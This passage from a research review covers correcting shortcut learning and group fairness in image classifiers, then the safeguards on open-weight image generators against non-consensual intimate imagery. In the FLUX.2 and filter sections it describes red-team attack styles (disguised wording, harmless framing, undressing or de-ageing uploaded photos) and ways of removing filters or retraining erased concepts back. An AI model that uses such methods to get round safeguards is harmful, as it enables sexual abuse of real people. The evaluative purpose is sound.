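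None of these methods can supply a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues used last-layer retraining to make a classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but a network trained from scratch on pictures without reliable textures reached 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve results for the worst group while the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. When the useful features are missing or too weak, the engineer needs to train the network again on better data.

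## Do corrected classifiers stay corrected in new settings?

Engineers tune a correction on a particular set of pictures, whose group labels may be wrong. Suppose the labels for CelebA's training set listed 2% of its 22,880 blond women as men. Blond men are so rare in the set that these 458 women would make up a quarter of the group labelled "blond men". A classifier that got 98% of the women and 41% of the men right would seem to get 55% of the blond men right, and an edit meant to help blond men would be tuned partly on women.

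The labels may also omit the group that matters. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the medically important groups in the COVID-19 pandemic changed with new variants, vaccines and treatments. The paper also proves a limit on group DRO, which trains a network for whichever known group is doing worst. However the population is divided into groups, there is at least one group for which one of two things is true when it is left out. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible for the worst of the remaining groups, or some classifier that is optimal for those groups does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The proof doesn't imply that every omitted group does worse.

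Even with the right groups and correct labels, the link between the misleading feature and the correct answer may differ in a new setting. Suppose one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients, while another uses it for everyone on a ward. The look of a portable X-ray predicts illness at the first hospital but not at the second. An edit that reduces the classifier's reliance on that look just enough for the first hospital may not reduce it enough for the second.

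### When one shortcut replaces another

A shortcut is a misleading feature that a classifier relies on. Waterbirds has one obvious shortcut, the background, but real pictures usually have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens when a method corrects only one of two shortcuts. Each picture is a collage of a car, a city or country background, and an extra object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell "city cars", such as hatchbacks, from "country cars", such as trucks, and the shortcuts are the background and the extra object.

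In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, and only one picture in 400 has neither matching. An ordinary classifier scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost when the background, the object or both didn't match the car.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
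|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object more than doubled. Last-layer retraining shifted less error from one shortcut to the other, but it also corrected less. Yet accuracy improved in every case on the hardest pictures, where both the background and the object mislead. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would therefore have shown steady progress and missed the new errors.

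Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both can happen. In a simplified model, the classifier adds up the evidence for the right answer:

$$M=s_c+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j$$

Here s_c is the strength of the feature the classifier should use, and each s_j is the strength of a shortcut the correction hasn't removed. The answer is right if M is above zero. Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5.

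| What misleads | Score before | Score after removing the background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Background | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Object | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Before the correction, the classifier got some pictures with a misleading object right because a helpful background outweighed the object. The correction removes the background's influence, so the classifier now gets those pictures wrong, although its worst-group accuracy has risen. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy. Removing them all isn't always necessary, because the remaining shortcuts can't cause errors in any group once the proper feature outweighs them combined.

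The same thing happened with photographs. Alavi added a second shortcut, a photo agency's watermark, to a version of Waterbirds and corrected the classifier by retraining it on pictures with changed backgrounds or watermarks, not by editing its weights. Correcting for the background alone raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

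In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, correcting a classifier for four of them reduced its accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. An engineer who knew about only the first four might not have noticed the drop. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), evaluations mostly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, but do not establish that it now uses relevant features.

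Training on more data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tested foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One of them, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion pictures. With a newly trained last layer, it lost 20 points of accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, while an ordinary model of the same design lost 50. But mismatched backgrounds lowered SWAG's accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary model.

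### Fairness at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 classifiers on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The classifiers covered four diagnostic tasks and four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), using six training methods with 12 settings each and three repetitions.

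They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, that error rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier misses. For the label "no finding", it is the share of ill patients whom the classifier calls healthy.

At the Boston hospital, ordinary classifiers for an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods such as group DRO could close this gap with little change in overall accuracy.

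The size of a classifier's fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict its gap elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the classifiers that were fairest by age in Boston were also the fairest in the outside data, with a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so classifiers that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. In the other eight, fairness carried over at least moderately well.

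A classifier can develop an error gap between groups in a new setting even if it had almost none in the original one. One ordinary classifier, trained in California to recognise X-rays with no finding, had almost the same error rate for women and men there. On X-rays from Boston, its rate of wrongly calling ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. No correction tuned on the Californian gap could have prevented this, because that gap was almost zero.

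Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a better way to choose a classifier for use at another hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the classifier whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method on average was DANN, which trains the network so that a second classifier can't identify the group from its features. The paper's p-values, some as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, exaggerate the certainty, since they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results. Only the Boston and California datasets recorded race, so the findings on race come from testing at only one other hospital.

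A newer study, *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), complicates that advice. The researchers kept a foundation model called Rad-DINO unchanged and trained small add-ons to detect eight findings, such as pneumonia, using four different combinations of the model's layers. The add-ons that used the early layers revealed the least about race but had some of the largest differences in performance between groups.

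Gupta and colleagues compared how well the model ranked ill patients above healthy ones in each group, while Yang and colleagues compared errors at a fixed cut-off. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more of the ill patients in one. Gupta and colleagues also compared only a few add-ons and used X-rays from a single hospital. Their results don't refute the finding about unseen hospitals, but they are a good reason not to treat hiding race as proof that a model is fair.

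The most encouraging result comes from a correction similar to last-layer retraining. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of an X-ray classifier with a large set of decision trees. Before the change, performance differed by 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 between age groups and 8.7 between races. Combining the new last layer with active learning, which adds uncertain or underrepresented cases to the training data, reduced the differences most, both on the Californian data used for training and on data from Boston. An improvement can therefore carry over to another hospital, though this was again tested at only one.

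All of these studies used stored X-rays rather than following a corrected classifier in daily use, so they measured predictions and not what doctors did with them. The closest evidence comes from outside tests of uncorrected systems. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system catches) mostly stayed above 85% in outside tests, but specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by up to 24%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found more false alarms when models moved between X-ray datasets. A corrected classifier would face the same changes in patients and scanners, and the extra false alarms might affect one group more than others. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep monitoring each group's results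 after installing a system, and note that the US regulator didn't require tests on outside data.

### Why removing an attribute can fail

Hiding an attribute such as sex or race from the last layer could be a more general solution than tuning error rates, because the classifier would be unable to use that attribute. But many methods rely on a probe to find the attribute in the network's features, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe can learn to use features other than the attribute.

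Suppose the attribute is the background in Waterbirds. Most birds on water are waterbirds, so the bird's appearance also helps to predict the background. Even if the background features alone would give perfect predictions, the probe may also use the bird's features, because using both can separate the training examples by a wider margin. Removing the features the probe uses then also removes some information about the bird.

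INLP (iterative nullspace projection) is a well-known method of this kind. It trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction w from the features x, and repeats the process with a new probe. If w has length 1, each removal is

$$x'=x-(w\cdot x)\,w$$

For example, suppose the first number in x describes the bird, the second describes the background, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of the correct (0, 1). The classifier is already fair because it uses only the first number, and it outputs "waterbird" if that number is positive.

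| Picture | Features before | Features after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | Landbird |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | Waterbird |

Before the removal, the classifier doesn't distinguish the two birds. Afterwards, it classifies them by their backgrounds. Further rounds of removal can't restore the lost information, and enough of them can destroy all the useful features.

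Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with text classifiers that didn't initially use the unwanted attribute, so a good removal method should have left them alone. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the attribute to be removed was the presence of words such as "never". The removal method INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance when the attribute was correlated with the right answer. Stopping the removal when accuracy began to fall didn't solve the problem. In a test with artificial sentences, the resulting classifier relied on the unwanted attribute more than it had at the start.

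Adversarial training, in which the network learns to defeat the probe, didn't fully remove the attribute either. DANN works this way, yet it did best at unseen hospitals. Both results can be true because incomplete removal can still reduce the difference in errors. The results also mean that a probe's failure to find an attribute is weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using it.

As a more direct measure, Kumar and colleagues compare the edited classifier f with one trained on data in which the attribute never varies:

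$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\text{Acc}_f}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}\right|$$

Both accuracies cover only the examples where the usual correlation fails. If the clean classifier gets 90% of them right and the edited one gets 72%, the score is 0.2. A score near zero suggests that the edited classifier no longer relies on the attribute.

Removing a concept can be just as destructive with images. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, removed background information from Waterbirds features until a linear probe could hardly detect it. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 27.9% with INLP and to 13.7% with LEACE. Because LEACE uses a formula instead of a trained probe, badly trained probes can't explain all of the damage. It comes partly from the correlation between birds and backgrounds, as He and colleagues' proof would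 predict.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to avoid the damage with a formula that removes the attribute but preserves the features' covariance with the right answer. They also proved that this makes no difference if the engineer then retrains the last layer without penalising large weights, because methods that delete the same directions then lead to the same predictions, whatever they do to the rest. In Pont and Garth's comparison, the formula and LEACE had the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 13.7%.

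Pont and Garth had more success when they first trained a transformation of the features that separates bird from background. LEACE then gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 56.5% without any removal. But training the transformation requires labels for both the bird and the background, and those labels would also be enough for last-layer retraining.

### When the attribute should stay

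Sometimes the attribute is medically relevant, as sex is to the risk of breast cancer. Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier should then rely on the attribute as much as its true effect on the disease justifies, rather than ignore it.

Age similarly helps predict an enlarged heart. In the Californian X-rays that Mottez and colleagues used, 15.4% of the older patients had the condition, compared with 10.3% of the younger ones and 12.2% overall. Suppose an X-ray shows a sign that is four times as likely in patients with an enlarged heart as in those without. The probability of the condition is then about 42% for an older patient and 31% for a younger one. A classifier that can't use age would give both 36%, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one.

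When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier generally can't have equal error rates across groups and also give accurate probabilities for each. Yang and colleagues saw this conflict for "no finding", where the classifiers with the smallest differences in errors between age groups tended to have the largest differences in how inaccurate their probabilities were. Equalising errors can also make a classifier worse for everyone.

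Whether to hide race from a classifier is harder to judge. In the same Californian data, 18.3% of Black patients had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of white patients. The difference may reflect income, access to care or who gets an X-ray at that hospital, and any of these can change from place to place. A classifier that learned the difference in California could mislead doctors elsewhere. Yang and colleagues would leave decisions about such indirect causes to the people who deploy the system. Before hiding an attribute, those people would need to know why it predicts the disease and whether that reason holds where they work.

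### Shortcuts that can be checked directly

The case for a targeted correction is strongest when the shortcut is known, has no medical meaning and works the same way everywhere, as with a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which COVID-19 classifiers performed much worse without such cues. An engineer can blank out the tag, or paste one hospital's tag onto another's X-ray, and see whether the diagnosis changes. It shouldn't, because the patient is the same. This check needs no group labels, and the engineer can repeat it at every new hospital.

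In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues found that classifiers had learned to associate Chinese text with cartons, since many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark of such text across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to ordinary test pictures reduced one classifier's accuracy by 25.4 points. After they retrained its last layer on pictures with random watermarks, the loss was only 5.8 points. Correcting this shortcut hardly changed the classifier's reliance on backgrounds and textures.

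The correction also has to change the shortcut without changing anything else. On the Waterbirds version with two shortcuts, Alavi's automated method reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.0% with exact changes to backgrounds and watermarks. It reached 78.9% when an image generator made the changes, partly because many of the generated pictures still had the old kind of background. Changing the bird by mistake did more harm. In a test that corrected only the background shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the training pictures had the wrong bird pasted in under the old label.

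A tag on an X-ray is easy to blank out exactly, but changing the patient's apparent age also changes the bones and lungs. A chest drain falls between the two. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) notes that classifiers for a collapsed lung do worse on patients without a drain. Digitally removing the drain would mean inventing the lung behind it, but a hospital can test the classifier on patients who haven't had a drain yet, who also most need a diagnosis.

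If a tag always sits in the same corner of the X-ray, covering it before classification is simpler than editing the classifier. But the classifier might still identify the hospital from the scanner's contrast or the way staff position patients, so it still needs to be tested on another hospital's X-rays.

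## What has happened when edited models were released to the public?

Releasing an edited image generator to the public is a harder test than using a classifier in a new hospital, because some of the people who download the generator want what its developer tried to remove. Few developers describe their safeguards in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. The best-documented case is FLUX.2, a family of open-weight image generators. Black Forest Labs trained the models to suppress non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material before releasing them. How much this training helped depends partly on how much filters and cleaner training data can achieve without it.

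### Filters and who controls them

Yang, Wu and colleagues (*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, 2026) measured how often image editors block unsafe requests. These editors change an uploaded picture according to a typed instruction. The researchers paired 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions each. Three were neutral (such as improving the quality), three would reduce a risk (such as hiding sensitive content), and three were harmful. They sent all 5,940 pairs to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT Image and Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor. They also ran on their own computers the open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba's service uses.

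The table shows the share of requests each system blocked. The harmless requests are neutral edits of safe pictures and risk-reducing edits of any picture.

| System | Harmful instruction | Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, hosted | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

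The two Qwen rows concern the same model, so the difference between them comes from the little that Alibaba added around it. Gemini and GPT Image blocked most harmful instructions, but they responded mainly to the wording. When the instruction was harmful, the safety of the picture changed the block rate by less than half a percentage point. GPT Image refused every request with one harmful wording and allowed a third of those with another. The picture had more effect on both systems when it was sexual.

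An edited model responds to a harmful request with a picture that lacks the erased concept instead of refusing, so counting refusals doesn't measure whether the edit worked. Yang and colleagues counted refusals and didn't check what the returned pictures showed. A perfectly edited generator without filters would therefore have scored 0% in their test, the same as the downloaded Qwen.

A company can filter badly even when it controls its own servers. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled about two million public conversations with Grok on X between February 19 and March 27, 2026, after the first wave of abuse had caused a scandal. Grok made a picture in about 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those 50,000 conversations led to a non-consensual sexualised picture of a real person. Such pictures appeared throughout the five weeks. Users asked for less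 clothing or more nudity in 42% of these cases and for a sexualised outfit in 54%, sometimes both, so an edit that erased only nudity would have missed many of them.

Filters on a downloaded model work only if the user runs them. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with FLUX.2 [dev], the largest of its open-weight FLUX.2 models. The licence requires users to run them or review images by hand, and the company says it may check known deployers at random. A private user who ignores the licence can remove the filters, as users did with the first Stable Diffusion.

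Even people who build public apps on these models rarely add filters. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let anyone try a model in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They used a language model to read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these apps checked the finished output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. An app's code doesn't show whether the model's weights were edited, so we can't tell from this review how many of the models had protection of their own.

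### Cleaner training data

Data cleaning leaves no separate filter to switch off, but a developer with a finished model must train a new one on the cleaned data, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Most of the edits described earlier take between a few seconds and a few hours.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how people used the cleaned model, Stable Diffusion 2. They searched Civitai, a site where people share adapted models and the pictures they make, for terms such as "nude". They found at least 179,345 hits for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1 and its variants but only 128 for version 2. They also counted 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 and 186 of version 2. They present the contrast as a success for data cleaning.

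Most of that contrast arose because hardly anyone adapted version 2 for any purpose. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of sexual to other variants, which was 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. This implies about 76,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and 930 of version 2, a roughly 80-fold difference. Sexual variants fell from about a third of the total to a sixth, which is a substantial drop but much smaller than the 199-fold difference in their number.

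Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, assessed a more specific proposal, removing all pictures of children from the training data. They conclude that current methods give limited protection if a company keeps its model's weights private and none if it publishes them. Filtering also makes the model worse at generating images of harmless things connected with children. Creţu told Koltermann (2026) in an interview, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without saying which measures they have put in place or how well these work.

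A generator trained on filtered data can still combine permitted parts into a forbidden image, as Friedrich and colleagues found with their repeatedly cleaned training sets. Editing the trained model can target the combination itself, for example by teaching the model not to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. But the parts stay in the model, which may make the combination easy to relearn. Filtering and editing are therefore better seen as complements, and Black Forest Labs used both.

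### The FLUX.2 test

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe*, a February 2026 announcement, says the company first removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, along with known abuse material. The company then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both for typed prompts and for uploaded photographs, which is concept erasure in the broad sense. Neither the announcement nor the model card for FLUX.2 [dev] gives the training objective, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles ESD, concept ablation or something else.

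Black Forest Labs hired another company, Cinder, to attack the models before each of five releases. Cinder sometimes asked for forbidden pictures directly. At other times it hid the request in a harmless context, disguised the wording, or tried to assemble the picture from features that were harmless on their own. With uploaded photographs, it tried to undress a person, make someone look younger, or merge several people into one scene. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts in total, and people judged the results. For example, they labelled a picture as potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) if it showed someone undressed but still identifiable.

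The fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models saved during development. The released models also had less than a tenth as many violations as popular open-weight models from other developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The comparison with earlier checkpoints is better evidence about the edit. Both versions were trained on the same cleaned data and had similar architectures, so most of the difference should come from the later training, although the smaller models were also compressed through distillation, which could have changed their behaviour. The comparison also suggests that data cleaning alone was not enough, since the earlier checkpoints still produced violations that fine-tuning removed. But the size of the reduction varied widely. If an early checkpoint had failed on 500 of 1,000 prompts, a 98% cut would leave 10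 failures and a 77% cut would leave 115.

The comparison with rivals is harder to interpret. Black Forest Labs published each model's rate only relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A tenfold advantage could mean 5% against 50% or 0.5% against 5%, and that difference would matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the model without filters. The mix of attacks also varied, because models that couldn't edit photographs faced only the text prompts.

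Cinder's role may also have favored FLUX.2. Its early tests helped Black Forest Labs decide what to fix, and Cinder then ran the final comparison. FLUX.2's training, unlike its rivals', was therefore informed by Cinder's style of attack. It is unclear from the announcement whether the final prompts were new. The improvement may still be real, but FLUX.2's advantage over its rivals could shrink if someone else writes the prompts.

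The largest gap in the test, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges, is that it didn't measure what happens when someone trains the model further or attaches a LoRA. The company expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs. That may be right, but in the laboratory experiments with older generators, a few minutes of training brought erased objects back, which is a reason to measure it.

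Filters could catch most of what the edit missed, according to further tests with Cinder. This helps on a hosted service, or when a business follows the licence. But the smallest FLUX.2 models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require filters, and Black Forest Labs expects these to be the models people run most widely on their own computers. The company's edits were strongest in these models, which had the fewest violations.

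### Tests by outsiders

In *InGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba compared one of the five models, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base, with four other open-weight generators. They used five older prompt sets and a new one, RevGen, whose prompts a vision-language model generated from real pictures. The table shows how often another vision-language model classified the resulting pictures as pornographic.

| Prompt set | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | Range for the four others |
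|---|---|---|
| RevGen | 30.5% | 47.1–76.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 52.8% | 44.8–60.3% |
| Six-CD | 11.2% | 17.0–55.3% |
| I2P | 3.2% | 4.3–16.5% |
| T2ISafety | 3.0% | 8.9–19.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1.2% | 2.7–25.5% |

FLUX.2 had the lowest rate on every set except Ring-A-Bell, where the percentages are consistent with totals of only a few dozen prompts and the differences could be chance. Alibaba makes competing models, so its researchers had no obvious reason to favor FLUX.2. Their results support the claim that FLUX.2 is safer than its rivals, but not the claimed size of the difference. In 24 comparisons with another model, FLUX.2's rate was more than ten times lower only once, and on RevGen it was between 1.5 and 2.5 times lower.

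But the two tests measured different things. Black Forest Labs concentrated on real people and children, and on uploaded photographs as well as text. *InGuard* covers text prompts for pornography in general, most of which would be legal if everyone shown were an invented adult. A model could be much better than other models at refusing to undress a photographed person but only somewhat better at avoiding nudity in general. No outside group has yet repeated the NCII part of Cinder's evaluation on the same models and published the rates, so the tenfold figure still rests on the commissioned test.

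*InGuard* also proposes a defense that adjusts risky prompts and checks the partly generated image while the model runs. On RevGen, this brought all five models to a safety rate of about 98%. As with other run-time methods, people who run the model privately can leave it out.

By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model completed most of the harmful edits in a test outside the categories that Black Forest Labs targeted. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) gave the model 300 editing tasks with pictures of invented people and scenes. Of these, 100 were ordinary edits, 100 were defamatory and 100 involved graphic violence. Human raters judged that the model had completed 267 of the tasks. Even if that included all 100 ordinary edits, it completed at least 167 of the 200 harmful ones.

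This is consistent with Cinder's results, because the company had trained the model to suppress sexual abuse and not defamation. But "ten times fewer violations" doesn't cover every harm to a person whose photograph someone has stolen. She could lose a job over a fabricated picture of her committing a crime, and the picture need not contain anything that a developer could erase. Grebe and colleagues point out that an instruction that is otherwise harmless can do harm when someone applies it to a particular person.

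One proposal is for people to protect their own photographs before posting them. The method makes small changes to the pixels that scatter the editing model's attention, so that it can no longer pick out details of the original picture. According to an automatic judge, this cut FLUX.2's success on the 300 tasks from 81% to 3%. The protection also worked on fine-tuned and distilled versions of FLUX.2, but less well on a second model, FIBO-Edit. Users can't switch it off in the model's settings, as they can with a filter. But it does nothing for photographs already online, and the owner has to prepare each picture against a particular model.

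### Adapted models and undressing tools

Most people who misuse an open-weight generator probably don't use the version its developer released. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 models of real people, most of them on Civitai, where users were uploading nearly 2,400 a month by December 2024. A few users supplied much of the total, including one who had uploaded 975. More of the models are probably meant for making sexual pictures than are labeled that way, because the site forbids such pictures of real people.

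The number of uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux.1, the predecessor of FLUX.2. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of the popular Flux variants they studied were for making pictures of identifiable people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Within about five months, the Flux ones had nearly as many downloads on Civitai as their older Stable Diffusion counterparts, about 720,000 compared with 760,000.

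Counts like these may soon miss most misuse. Older generators needed a LoRA because they couldn't draw a private person from a single photograph. FLUX.2 and other recent editors can take a face from an uploaded picture without any extra training. Someone who wants to misuse them no longer has to make or download an adapted model, so they leave no trace on a sharing site.

For AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face in June 2026, uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in plain words for the same person topless. Seven of the nine models complied. The test used one prompt and no tricks, so the result is evidence of how easily someone with no skill can use these tools to make such images.

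*Unmoderated by Design* doesn't name the nine models or say whether developers had edited any of them, so the compliance of seven models is not evidence that edits fail. Those seven may never have been edited. The two that didn't comply may have been edited, trained on cleaner data, or less capable. Without the names, readers can't check whether FLUX.2 was among the nine or whether it complied.

The same researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, although it is unclear how many of the others involved real people rather than AI-generated ones.

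Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum, because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual content. But the figure could also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and a person determined to undress somebody might try more often than one who wants to remove a background. Either way, demand on these Spaces was substantial. In August 2026, AI Forensics added that it had built a program that can automatically find Spaces capable of making such pictures, so Hugging Face could run similar checks itself.

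Many users never see a model, because they go to websites that undress people in uploaded photographs. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026), an audit for the publication Indicator, found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the EU ban took effect in December 2026. The ten had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The reporters also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

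At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the downloaded Qwen editor refuses nothing. The label doesn't show which version the sites use or whether they have trained it further, and it could be wrong.

### Do people simply switch models?

An edited model may protect nobody if everyone it frustrates goes to an unedited one. Let p be the share of would-be abusers who still get what they want from the edited model, and s the share of the others who then get it elsewhere. The share who succeed in the end is

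$$p+s\,(1-p)$$

If an edit stops 90% of the people who try to misuse a model, and 30% of those stopped find another model, the share who succeed is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. A tenfold reduction in the laboratory becomes less than a threefold one in practice. Improving the edit until it stops 98% would lower the share only to 0.31, while halving the proportion who switch would lower it to 0.24. Once an edit works fairly well, the availability of other models matters more than further improvements to the edit.

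None of these studies measured s, but several provide indirect evidence about it. The clearest comes from Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained online that it was bad at generating nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. In one post that Kamachee and colleagues quote, a user wrote that people had abandoned it for that reason. Version 1 was still available, and the explicit pictures on Civitai came almost entirely from version 1 and its variants, so many users who wanted such pictures apparently stayed with the older model.

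The arrival of FLUX.1 suggests that people also switch models for better quality. If so, some users of unedited models could still switch to an edited one that produces much better images. FLUX.2 was among the most capable open-weight models at its release, so its edit is more valuable than the same edit in a mediocre generator, but only until an unedited model matches its quality.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Other people then saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about seven times as many on Civitai a few months earlier, so most may no longer have been publicly available. However, people who had already downloaded the models could keep their copies, and there may have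 been other archives.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that partial barriers still help. They compare deepfakes with pirated films, which remain available to anyone determined to find them. In one analysis they cite, removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may act on impulse and give up if the first tool fails. Early choices by large developers can also influence the rest of the industry, since others build on their models and datasets.

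The undressing sites are the main difficulty for this argument. A teenager doesn't have to compare open-weight models, install one or train a LoRA, because the site's operator has already done whatever was necessary. The operator has a commercial reason to find a model that will generate these images, and that one choice serves every visitor. An edit therefore deters unskilled people only if it also stops the skilled people who supply them, or if the sites become hard to reach. The piracy comparison fits the second possibility better, because it concerned links to films rather than the technology for copying them.

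New laws don't necessarily reduce demand either. Fontana and colleagues cite research by Cuevas and Ribeiro on three forums for sexual deepfakes, where activity did not fall after new regulation in the United States. Forum members are likely to be more committed than the average visitor to an undressing site, so the result may not apply to casual users.

### Why the figures can't settle the cause

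Kamachee and colleagues came closest to asking whether developers' choices affect misuse. For each of ten families of open-weight video generators, they divided the family's share of the sexual material on a site by its share of the other material. A ratio above 1 means that people use the model disproportionately for sexual content. On Reddit, for example, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40.1% of search hits in sexual forums and 15.8% in ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54. The table shows five of the ten families and what their developers reported about safeguards.

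| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and an archive | Videos on Civitai | Data cleaning reported | Safeguards after training reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | Briefly | No |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | No | No |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | No | No |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | No figure | Briefly | Yes |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No figure | Briefly | No |

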